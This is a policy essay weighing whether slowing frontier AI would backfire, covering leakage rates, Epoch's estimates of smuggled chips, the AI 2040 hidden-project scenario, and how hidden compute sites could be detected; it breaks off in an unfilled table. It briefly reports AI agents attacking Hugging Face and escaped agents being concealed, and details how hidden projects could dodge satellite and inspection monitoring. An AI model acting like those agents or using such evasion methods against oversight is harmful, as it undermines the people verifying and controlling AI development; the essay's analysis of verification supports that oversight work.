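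Military demand is less sensitive to price and regulation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in the broadcaster VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) A government with such aims has reason to keep developing AI regardless of what private companies do. Belrose similarly thinks the ban on chemical weapons is a poor precedent for a ban on advanced AI, because AI would have much greater military and economic value and each country would gain so much by cheating.

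Yet military demand depends partly on what the other side has. If American progress slowed, Chinese generals would have less to fear from American systems, which would be a reason to ease off, but also a better chance of overtaking them, which would be a reason to hurry. It is hard to judge from outside which reason would weigh more in Beijing.

### Whether China would pause

Bessent stated his claim about China as a fact, and President Trump seems to agree, having told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". The obvious place to look for support is the Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). An editorial in Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".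 Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the same newspaper argued that the American camps for and against slowing down both aim to contain China.

These hostile reactions were mostly to the terms on offer. Amodei had written that controlling the pace of frontier AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation, but the same essay defended the chip restrictions and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Rejecting an invitation to slow down and stay behind doesn't show what China would do if both sides slowed equally. Guo said that all parties should work together on AI, but that statement doesn't commit China to anything.

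Later events are also ambiguous. On 10 November Bessent, who had ruled out a pause two months earlier, described a new dialogue with Beijing. The two governments would exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. He added that competition would continue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese government is evidently willing to discuss some dangers of AI, but none of these measures limits how fast either country develops the technology.

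In a later version of its page *Mitigating pause failures*, PauseAI rejects the assumption that China would refuse to pause. PauseAI is right that nobody has tested it. Meanwhile, the American president has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology, so a Chinese official could quote him as proof that the Americans won't pause. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, says in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) that one side's restraint makes sense only if it expects its rival to hold back as well.

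Even if Bessent is right, his claim supports less than people tend to conclude from it. If China keeps its present pace, American restraint can achieve less, but that restraint doesn't cause any additional Chinese development. Restraint would backfire through China only if it led Chinese developers to go faster or do more dangerous work than they otherwise would have. They might, if Beijing saw a chance to take the lead.

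Chinese developers might also slow down a little if American ones did. In September, American security agencies accused them of "distilling" the best American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation to keep up, slower American progress would give them less to learn from. But the agencies have an interest in making the accusation, and Chinese developers do plenty of original research, so the effect may be small.

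### Whether the replacement would be more dangerous

Belrose expects illegal laboratories to put "much less emphasis on safety than legal ones". This is plausible because people willing to break a law against dangerous research are unlikely to be the most worried about the danger, and they cannot easily ask outsiders for help.

Developers working in secret would also lose the corrections that come from being observed. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported similar but less serious incidents. Other developers could then look for the same faults in their own systems. The staff of a secret programme could learn from these reports but would contribute none, and if their own agents escaped, their managers would have a strong reason to keep quiet while other people were still at risk. No journalist, customer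 or independent evaluator could notice a fault that the staff had missed.

However, a hidden project is unlikely to sell its models to millions of people, so fewer strangers could misuse them. Its greater dangers are accidents that outsiders never hear about and the concentration of power among those who control the system. In a military programme, the intended use may be the main danger. A visible firm that keeps its best model to itself poses some of the same risks, and IFP warns that a company whose internal models are far ahead of those available to the public could gain a great deal of power.

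Work that leaves the leading firms without going into hiding does not necessarily become more dangerous. Researchers who leave San Francisco for a laboratory in another country may be just as careful there. Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights, which lets outside researchers study those models more closely than they can study most American ones, though it also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

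Belrose also argues that a pause would interrupt safety research by confining researchers to old models. Engineers make a system safe by testing it and correcting the faults they find. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, she points out, safety researchers had no general-purpose system to study and spent their time on theory that she considers mostly useless. She may be too hard on the theorists, but researchers do need systems to run experiments on.

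By 2026, however, researchers had far stronger models than GPT-4 and had not finished making them safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September, according to Axios, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A slowdown would give researchers more time to make these models safe. Belrose's objection would become serious if a freeze lasted so long that researchers had learned most of what they could from the existing models.

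### Whether going underground slows the work down

Some opponents of advanced AI welcome the prospect of driving it underground. They think AI is dangerous mainly because thousands of researchers read one another's results, and the companies that employ them can raise money and sell what they make. Small groups that could not publish, attract investors or serve customers would get much less done. Discoveries usually depend on earlier ones, and a hidden group cannot pass its discoveries on to the others.

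A simple calculation illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose 20 groups are looking for the same discovery, and each would need 20 months on average to make it alone. If their searches are independent and the chance of success is the same every month, the first success comes after about one month. If the groups publish, all of them can then start on the next problem, so ten discoveries in a row take about ten months. If none publishes, each group has to make all ten itself, which takes 200 months on average, and even the fastest would probably need around 100.

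These numbers are invented, and real secrecy is less complete, since hidden groups can read whatever others still publish, and people talk. But the reply seems mostly right about criminals, hobbyists and small firms, who would also struggle to pay for a large training run. If a ban left frontier development only to such groups, it would have achieved most of its purpose, even if all of them were reckless.

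Secrecy would hinder a well-funded state programme less. Taxes fund it, so it needs no investors or customers, and it can share results among its own staff without publishing them. Suppose a government employs the researchers of ten of the 20 groups and lets them share their findings internally. By the same calculation, they make a discovery every two months and need 20 months to make all ten discoveries. Secrecy has then doubled the time, whereas it multiplied the time of a typical isolated group by 20.

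The state programme would still be unable to hire people who refuse to do secret work, would get no complaints from customers about faults, and might repeat mistakes that other laboratories had made and never written up. A government that expects a military advantage could decide to accept these handicaps, though. The reply therefore answers the fear of scattered illegal laboratories well, but it is much weaker against the more serious fear of a secret programme run by a major power.

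### How much work would have to move

When some firms hold back, others may take up part of the activity they give up. The leakage rate is the share that others take up. The idea comes from climate policy, where economists study how far limits on emissions in one country increase emissions in others.

Here is an illustrative example, with invented figures. The leading firms give up 100 units of risky work, and others add 20 units that they would not otherwise have done. The leakage rate is 20%, and the total amount of risky work falls by 80 units. Let each unit that the firms gave up carry a danger of 1, and each added unit a danger of *d*. The change in total danger is then

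20*d* − 100

which is positive only if *d* is greater than 5. Restraint backfires only if each added unit is more than five times as dangerous as the work it replaces. In general, *d* must exceed 1 divided by the leakage rate.

| Leakage rate | How dangerous each added unit must be for restraint to backfire |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 10 times as dangerous |
| 20% | More than 5 times |
| 50% | More than twice |
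| 100% | More than equally dangerous |

Premise 5, as usually stated, is therefore too weak. If replacement work is exactly as dangerous as the original, restraint backfires only if others add more work than the firms gave up. At lower rates of leakage, the replacement work has to be considerably more dangerous than the original for restraint to backfire.

Some of the 20 added units may come from firms competing openly. If those firms add 15 units, each as dangerous as before, and secret projects add 5, then restraint backfires only if the secret work is more than 17 times as dangerous per unit as the open work, since (100 − 15) ÷ 5 = 17. Anyone who believes that restraint backfires mainly because of hidden projects must therefore expect either a great deal of hidden work or a small amount that is extraordinarily dangerous.

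The danger could be extreme, because it may not rise in proportion to the amount of AI development. If the main threat is the first AI system able to improve itself without people, it matters most who builds that system and when. Suppose the leading firms would reach this point in two years at full speed and in four if they slowed down, while a secret state programme would get there in three years either way. If the firms slow down, the leakage rate is zero, because the programme does nothing extra in response. But the firms' two-year delay postpones the first such system by only one year, and the state programme builds it instead of a leading firm. Whether any hidden programme could keep to that schedule depends first of all on how many chips it can get.

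## Whether a hidden project could gather enough computing power

A hidden project would need chips that nobody is tracking, and many chips have already been diverted from official channels. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000 H100e, was about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly as much as xAI had at the time.

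A leading firm that secretly broke a promise would already have plenty of chips, so it wouldn't need to smuggle any. Most small groups couldn't afford enough. In the larger cases that Epoch lists, the hardware cost between about $15,000 and $25,000 per H100e before any smuggler's markup, so 100,000 H100e would cost roughly $2 billion. A few of the new laboratories have raised that much, but no criminal gang or university department has. That leaves governments, and the main question is how many chips one of them could collect without a rival being sure of it.

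### How Epoch counted smuggled chips

Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways, once from chips leaving legitimate supply chains outside China and once from chips that dealers sell inside China.

On the supply side, Epoch collected allegations from indictments and press investigations. These total nearly 300,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost nine tenths of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting chips worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the chips got there. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, most of them newer and faster than the H100,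 come to about 111,000 H100e. Epoch's simulations allow for the possibility that none reached China.

Epoch then has to guess how much smuggling went undetected, which is the largest source of uncertainty on the supply side. It assumes that investigators and reporters detected about a quarter of all smuggling, with a plausible range of 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the top at 60%). Nobody knows the true detection rate for chips, so Epoch borrowed from estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 of the alleged H100e really arrived, the true total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%.

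Epoch estimated the market inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Newspaper investigations in 2024 had found 70 to 100 dealers, and Epoch assumed a typical dealer sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added a margin for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the supply-side estimate.

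The two methods are rough but give similar results, which is mildly reassuring. However, several of the same dealers appear in both sets of cases, and both methods rely heavily on what journalists happened to find. Epoch combined the results by averaging random draws from each, which makes the final range too narrow if both methods err in the same direction. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100e, but his figure is not much of an independent check because he started from a 2024 study that Epoch also used for its market estimate.

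### Who has the smuggled chips

Epoch's evidence is about sellers and includes little about what buyers do with the chips. Some of the buyers seem ordinary. One $120 million order on Epoch's list was for a Chinese appliance maker. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, lists a university's contract for a facial-recognition server and smart classrooms.

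C4ADS (2026) found that most of the institutions buying restricted chips through the contracts it examined had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. It also identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 1% of the sum in the Supermicro case. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents and concludes that China's armed forces are acquiring advanced American chips. None of this is evidence that anyone has assembled hundreds of thousands of these chips in one secret laboratory.

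If a new kind of forensic analysis is right, well-known Chinese companies have used restricted chips. Fakti's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets* describes work that the researcher Will Depue published in November 2026. Training starts from random weights, and the order of those random numbers depends partly on the hardware that generated them. Some of that pattern survives in the finished model. Depue found the pattern of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. His method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had previously named their hardware. It cannot distinguish a smuggled chip from one that the developer rented abroad. Still, these companies announce their models and let people download them, so they are very different from a hidden project.

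A government could take chips away from such users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100e, including foreign machines that Chinese customers use remotely. Half a million H100e would be more than a sixth of that, and the companies losing them are already short of compute. Tencent's president has said that its model training will slow, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, and smaller developers such as DeepSeek must keep releasing new models to raise money. The same article cites an IFP estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Rented machines would suit a secret project poorly because their foreign owners can switch them off. Beijing would therefore have to take most of the compute for a secret laboratory from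 the public ones, which are now competing with American firms.

### What a state could divert before a deal

The most detailed attempt to model a hidden project is *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which means AI smarter than humans in every way, and so delay it until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't expect it to happen. *AI 2040* tries to predict what would follow if it did, including cheating.

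Under Plan A, both governments move their chips into data centres that the other side can inspect, so a government planning to cheat would want to set chips aside beforehand. A supplement on hidden projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that a Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that both countries act competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says the governments could track down all but 1.5% of existing chips.

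In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The supplement's range therefore corresponds to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e, with a median of about 1.5 million. One branch of the scenario follows a smaller Chinese project with about 500,000.

Half a million H100e is a plausible number, since smugglers may already have brought more than that into China by 2025. But it matters less as the rest of the world keeps buying chips. It would have been over 2% of the global stock in 2025, but is only 0.25% in the scenario's 2029.

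In that branch, according to one reader, the hidden project reaches superintelligence only in about 2044. If everyone had kept racing, someone would have reached it in about 2031, a year after the deal took full effect. The reader was baffled that a secret laboratory would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially since the plan lets it read everyone else's research. The authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little. About half of the 200 million H100e goes into AI research and development, so the hidden project has one two-hundredth of the compute that the open world uses for that purpose.

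The delay is still much smaller than the shortage. With 200 times less compute, the last year of work takes about 14 years, not 200. Fourteen is close to the square root of 200, as if research speed rose with the square root of compute. This is a rough description of the result, not the paper's own model, but it helps show how sensitive the timetable is. The same work would take less than four years if speed rose with the fourth root of compute, and more than fifty if it rose with compute to the power of three quarters. Nobody can measure this relationship for research on systems that don't exist yet.

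There is decent evidence that compute matters a lot. In a paper urging the American government to speed up the construction of data centres and power plants, Anthropic reported that models' capabilities "continue to grow predictably" with the compute and energy used to train them. The company had an interest in that conclusion, though few researchers would dispute it. But the timetable also depends on whether a bigger laboratory makes discoveries faster, which is a separate question.

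The progress of Chinese developers is hard to reconcile with the estimate that a 200-fold shortage of compute would cause a delay of more than a decade. By the figures from 80,000 Hours, they trail American developers by only about half a year with a sixteenth of the compute. A common rule of thumb also suggests a shorter delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one or two years, and extending the rule to a 200-fold advantage gives a lead of between two and five years.

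The comparison is less damaging than it looks because Chinese companies are following American ones. They can study American models, train on their answers and rent American chips abroad, and their own stock of chips grows each year. After a deal, the hidden project would have no stronger model to imitate once it reached the agreed ceiling. Inspectors in the chip factories would also keep it from buying more chips, so it would have only those it had hidden at the start. The rule of thumb and the Chinese record both describe followers whose resources are growing. Even so, anyone who takes them seriously should probably expect the hidden project to arrive somewhat sooner than 2044.

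Two other choices make the timetable longer. The branch gives the project 500,000 H100e, a third of the median estimate, and having the median amount would presumably save several years. The deal also begins before AI systems can do most AI research. One co-author has said that hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal came after that point, since the cheating government could then hide AI systems capable of doing research along with the chips.

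Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects, that substantial uncertainty remains, and that more work could improve the analysis considerably. "More than a decade" is therefore best read as the result of one reasonable set of assumptions.

Tighter limits on visible developers also make a hidden project of a given size matter more. A member of the scenario's team made this point about a more drastic plan, in which governments dismantle the chip industry. He thought a hidden project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, because the open world would have so many more. If the open world had given up its chips and negotiations dragged on into the 2040s, the same project might have improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research.

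### What 100,000 chips can train

It helps to work out what a particular number of chips could do. Take 100,000 H100e and run them for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% of their top speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about 30 times the 10²⁵ FLOP that Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024. A project far smaller than the one in *AI 2040* could therefore train a larger model than any on sale that year.

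It looks less impressive beside more recent computing resources. If xAI had used all of its roughly 660,000 H100 equivalents in the same way at the end of 2025, it could have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Companies don't normally devote every chip to one run, so this is a ceiling, not an estimate of the computing power used for any actual model. Leading developers seldom publish the size of their newest training runs, but their chip stocks give some idea of the scale.

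The cost of a single training run is also a poor measure of the cost of a research programme. The best-known case of confusing the two is DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for just $6 million, after which Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. The $6 million covered only the final run, after DeepSeek had settled the model's design. It left out salaries and all the earlier experiments, including failed ones.

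Before a large training run, engineers test many ideas on smaller models to see which are worth scaling up. Afterwards they need chips for reinforcement learning, evaluations, and running the finished model for users. If all this takes three times as much compute as the run itself, 100,000 H100e can produce one model of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, instead of the four in the simple calculation.

The next model would be even harder to train. An open company that wants to use ten times as much compute can buy more chips, but a hidden project with a fixed stock has to run the same chips for ten times as long. That means 900 days of uninterrupted training for a single model, with no chips left for experiments. Its engineers would have thought of better training methods by then, so starting later would probably have been the better choice.

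Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate that an openly declared national project in the United States could bring forward the growth in training compute by about two years. Such a project could order chips and power stations in public. A hidden project would lose that advantage because orders of that size are easy to see.

### Doing more with the same chips

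A project that cannot add chips can still improve its methods. RAND reports that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A developer who kept up with that pace could get nearly three times as much out of the same chips each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8).

Published estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency go as high as 60-fold, and much of the disagreement is about what to count. Measuring the compute needed to predict text equally well mostly captures improvements in the first stage of training. Measuring the compute needed to match a certain score on reasoning or coding tests gives larger gains, because it also captures better data and later stages of training. Gains are also larger for a developer who reproduces what somebody else has already achieved, for example by training on a stronger model's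 answers. A hidden project might therefore gain efficiency at the high rate while it was catching up, then at something closer to the low rate once nobody was ahead of it.

The difference matters enormously for the timetable. If methods improve by a factor of *r* every year, a fixed stock of chips makes up a 200-fold shortage after log 200 ÷ log *r* years:

| Annual gain in efficiency | Years to make up a 200-fold shortage |
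|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13 |
| 3 times | 4.8 |
| 10 times | 2.3 |
| 60 times | 1.3 |

If methods keep improving at the historical rate of about threefold a year, the hidden project could, in less than five years, do work that would have needed 200 times as many chips at the outset. This would take more than a decade only if methods improved much more slowly than they have so far.

*AI 2040* calls for slower progress in methods. Under its plan, governments would steer companies towards gains from bigger training runs, which a hidden project cannot copy, and away from new algorithms, which it can. The hidden project would also find it harder to improve methods by itself, because testing them takes compute. This makes the long timetable more reasonable than the table alone would suggest, but the timetable assumes that the world deliberately holds back algorithms, and the voluntary agreements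 of 2026 contain no such measure. If the leading firms merely trained smaller models and kept publishing ways to save compute, they would help any hidden project.

*AI 2040* also requires companies to make their research public, which seems likely to help a hidden project. It concedes that new architectures and better training recipes would leak immediately, but expects other improvements to be hard to transfer, such as huge collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, designs that fit one particular kind of chip, and methods that only help at large scale. RAND is more concerned about leaks and warns that stolen or leaked insights could compress years of progress.

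A sudden breakthrough would change any of these calculations. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader thought that researchers would probably discover a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case restrictions on giant data centres would achieve little. Another reader considered this unlikely because, in his view, about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. The field's history supports him so far, though it is short. Even without a breakthrough, chips and methods would steadily improve until an ordinary university could carry out dangerous training runs. Astral Codex Ten, which is sympathetic to the plan, concludes that such a deal has to achieve its purpose within a few decades.

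Training a model over many sites mainly reduces the need for fast connections between chips, rather than the amount of compute required. In ordinary training, the chips exchange their corrections to the weights at every step, so they need extremely fast connections and usually sit in one building. DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each group of chips work alone for many steps before the groups combine their results. Anthropic's co-founder Clark (2025) reported that a newer version cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold while reaching similar quality. DeepMind tried it on models with billions of weights, well below the size of the largest current ones. Clark pointed out that such methods undermine policies that rely on watching large data centres.

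Training a model across several sites does not increase the supply of chips. Twenty sites that each have the equivalent of 5,000 H100 chips have the equivalent of 100,000 in total, and coordinating them is likely to waste some of that capacity. But a government that had hidden chips in small batches could use them together without moving them to one place. This would affect its chances of being found much more than it would affect the size of the model it could train.

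### Finding the people

Money is unlikely to stop a Chinese state project. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* approvingly quotes Gerard DiPippo of RAND, who expects China's central and local governments to keep supporting high-tech industries even if the economy does poorly. Staff may be harder to find. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number of them stay there to work. But the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that China's supply of AI talent, though improving, was still insufficient for its open industry. A secret laboratory could recruit only people whom the government trusted and who were willing to stay away from conferences and publish nothing.

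A hidden project needs staff it can trust, and vetting them takes time. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that people are always the most likely source of leaks in a secret project. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, all of whom the FBI had to investigate, and a standard American background check today can take months or years. A hidden AI project could manage with far fewer people, especially if it took over an existing building. Still, a government with one year to prepare before a deal might well collect its chips faster than it could vet the engineers to use them. It could skip some of the checks, but that would increase the risk of a leak.

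A shortage of chips elsewhere could make it easier for a hidden project to recruit. A Shanghai investor told the Hindustan Times' correspondent that China's best engineers might change jobs or leave the country if they had no chips to work with. The investor was worried about emigration, but the same reasoning suggests that a secret laboratory with half a million H100e would appeal to engineers whose own companies had run short, particularly if the government had caused the shortage by taking those companies' chips.

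AI systems could eventually replace many of the missing researchers. *AI 2040* supposes that, without a deal, AI would have fully automated AI research by 2030. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find that evidence supports rapid progress towards automation, but they think it's less clear how much this would speed up the development of new capabilities. Automation would suit a hidden project because copies of a model need no background checks and won't resign or talk to journalists. But every H100 that runs an artificial researcher is unavailable for training or experiments, so a laboratory with a small, fixed stock of chips could end up with far more ideas than it could test.

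## Whether a hidden project would be found

A government that had collected 100,000 H100e and the engineers to use them would still need a site with 100 to 200 megawatts of power, at least twice what Epoch AI considers enough for a small city such as Albany. Outsiders can usually find a site of that size using photographs and public records if nobody is hiding it. A site a tenth as large is near the limit of what satellite images reveal, and a site of 1,000 H100e looks like any other mid-sized commercial building.

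### What gives a large site away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100e produces about 10 megawatts of it, and removing that much takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cooling towers are only economical above 5 to 10 megawatts, and that such a site needs only 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual, and it is visible in satellite images.

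Power use is another sign, because a data centre draws nearly the same amount day and night, unlike an office or a shop. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw steady power, as do cryptocurrency mines. American statistics list 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A utility would know that it had a 10-megawatt customer, but it couldn't tell from the meter that the customer was training AI.

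Buying and shipping chips also leaves records with manufacturers, customs officers and banks. A large site needs builders, electricians, guards and engineers, any of whom may talk. A small site needs fewer workers and attracts less notice from neighbours.

Epoch AI has used such signs to find data centres and estimate their size from the outside. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then use permits and company disclosures to work out each site's power and compute. TechSpot reports that they have also used land-use maps and gas turbine permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, and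 Huawei's disclosures.

However, Huawei wasn't hiding Horinger, and its own disclosures are part of the evidence. Epoch's record is good evidence that analysts can measure a large site once they know about it, but weaker evidence that they would discover one whose owner wanted to hide it.

### Who can use these signs

A foreign government can photograph a site from orbit without permission. Flying an aircraft over it requires access to the host country's airspace, and reading its electricity records requires the utility's cooperation. Ground sensors can detect the vibration of pumps and compressors, even at an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion. Intelligence agencies can also use informers and intercepted messages, but little is publicly known about how well all these methods work together.

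A government can do much more to find a hidden project at home, where it can require building permits and customs declarations, demand the utility's records, question staff under oath and search the premises. These powers would make a secret breach by an American company rather risky if the American government wanted to find it. But breaking a voluntary promise is usually not a crime, so officials may have no legal grounds to use these powers.

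Rival firms can't compel anyone to answer questions, but they know what to look for. They hire from the same small pool of engineers and order from the same manufacturers. They can also buy information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells companies a model of data-centre activity based partly on satellite images.

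Some AI companies use machines owned by their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains. Anthropic rents from Amazon and from Google, which competes with it directly. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer has rented, though it may know little about what they are computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that, with suitable reporting channels, a cloud provider could reasonably be expected to detect a violation on its own machines faster than an international inspector would. A company that owns its data centres, as xAI did, has no cloud provider that could detect a violation.

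Journalists and independent researchers have the weakest tools, since they depend on commercial photographs, public records and people willing to talk to them. But they publish what they find, which matters a great deal for cooperation between companies. An intelligence agency that discovers a hidden laboratory may keep quiet to protect its informer, so a firm that has promised to slow down could learn about a foreign project years after its own government did, or not at all. Baker and colleagues note that even when an agency shares its findings, outsiders have difficulty verifying them.

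### Three problems in enforcing a limit

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that compute must be supervised wherever anyone has enough of it to break an agreement. They divide the task into three parts: stopping misuse of supervised chips, bringing every new chip under supervision, and finding chips that are already hidden.

In supervised data centres, inspectors have to make sure nobody uses the chips for forbidden work. They can install cameras that reveal tampering, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some declared computations to see whether the results match. If they are still unsure, they can shut the facility down. Every chip is in a known building, so they can cut power to all of them from one place.

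Somebody has to track each new chip from the factory to a supervised data centre. This looks feasible because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

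Hidden capacity consists of chips that already exist outside the supervised data centres. Governments cannot switch these chips off as a last resort, because they have not found the buildings that house them.

A measure that works against large sites may not work against small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten define a measure's **enforcement breaking point** as the compute threshold at which it stops being effective. A rule with a lower threshold needs another measure to enforce it.

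Satellite images provide a worked example. Suppose that they reveal every site above 10,000 H100e and nothing smaller. A site just under this limit, running for a year (about 31.5 million seconds) at 40% of its top speed, could perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A site too small for satellites to detect would need about eight years to exceed a treaty limit of 10²⁷ FLOP per training run, but could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If a developer uses a single site and trains for one year, satellites could therefore miss violations of any limit below around 10²⁶ FLOP.

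Existing proposals are on both sides of that line. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, four of which set a strict limit on total training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. One proposal would also require monitoring of any cluster at least as powerful as 16 H100s. A cluster of that size is about 600 times too small for the satellites in the example to detect.

They conclude that detecting hidden capacity fails first as the threshold falls. The other two sub-problems concern chips that inspectors already know about and can check one by one, so a lower threshold makes that work more expensive but not impossible. A very low threshold would also weaken control over production, because a secret factory might then be able to make good enough chips. But the factory would still be bigger than the laboratories it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to detect the laboratories first.

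If governments first set up tracking for all new chips, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. The voluntary arrangements of 2026 track no chips, so anyone who wanted to be sure that nobody was building a hidden laboratory would have to keep searching indefinitely as the supply of untracked chips grew.

Koopmanschap and Barten limit themselves to technical feasibility. They assume that governments can get inspectors into the buildings, and they do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's inspections or what anyone would do after a detection. Their conclusion still seems sound, because it depends on the fact that inspectors can supervise a known chip at any scale, while an unknown one becomes harder to find as the site around it gets smaller.

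### How much compute outsiders have traced

Epoch traced 78% of the 20.2 million chips in its count to their owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. It is therefore much easier to find out how many chips a company owns than where they are.

The unit in these figures is almost certainly H100e, although the paper says chips. In its introduction to the data, Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total must be about 20 million. It also estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%, which fits the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten list for China. The number of physical chips would be different, because Epoch counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 H100e, for example, and chips slower than an H100 as less than one.

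Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the compute that is still untraced, leaving perhaps a million H100e unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It is less than the 1.475 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. It is also within the range of 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e that the supplement to *AI 2040* gives for a Chinese project in 2029.

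The bound is only approximate, however. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China, but its world total is based on manufacturers' sales, so it must include them. Some are probably counted under unidentified owners. Others may still be attributed to a company that has since passed them on, so even a chip that Epoch has traced to a buyer may now be elsewhere.

The share traced to buildings, however, is out of date. It seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which listed 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100e in November 2025. By September 2026 the catalogue covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by the end of November it had 99 sites. In ten months, a small research organisation had roughly tripled the share of compute it could locate.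 Most of the rest is presumably in ordinary data centres that nobody has catalogued yet.

Even a complete catalogue would not expose a secret breach in a known data centre, because Epoch tracks who owns the chips, not who uses them or for what.

### What is visible at each size

The table collects the findings of Koopmanschap and Barten for sites of different sizes. Their power figures assume H100 chips. The upper power figure in the last row comes from a study of underwater data centres, discussed below.

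| Size of site | Power | Outward appearance | Electricity users it resembles | If nobody hides it | If somebody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
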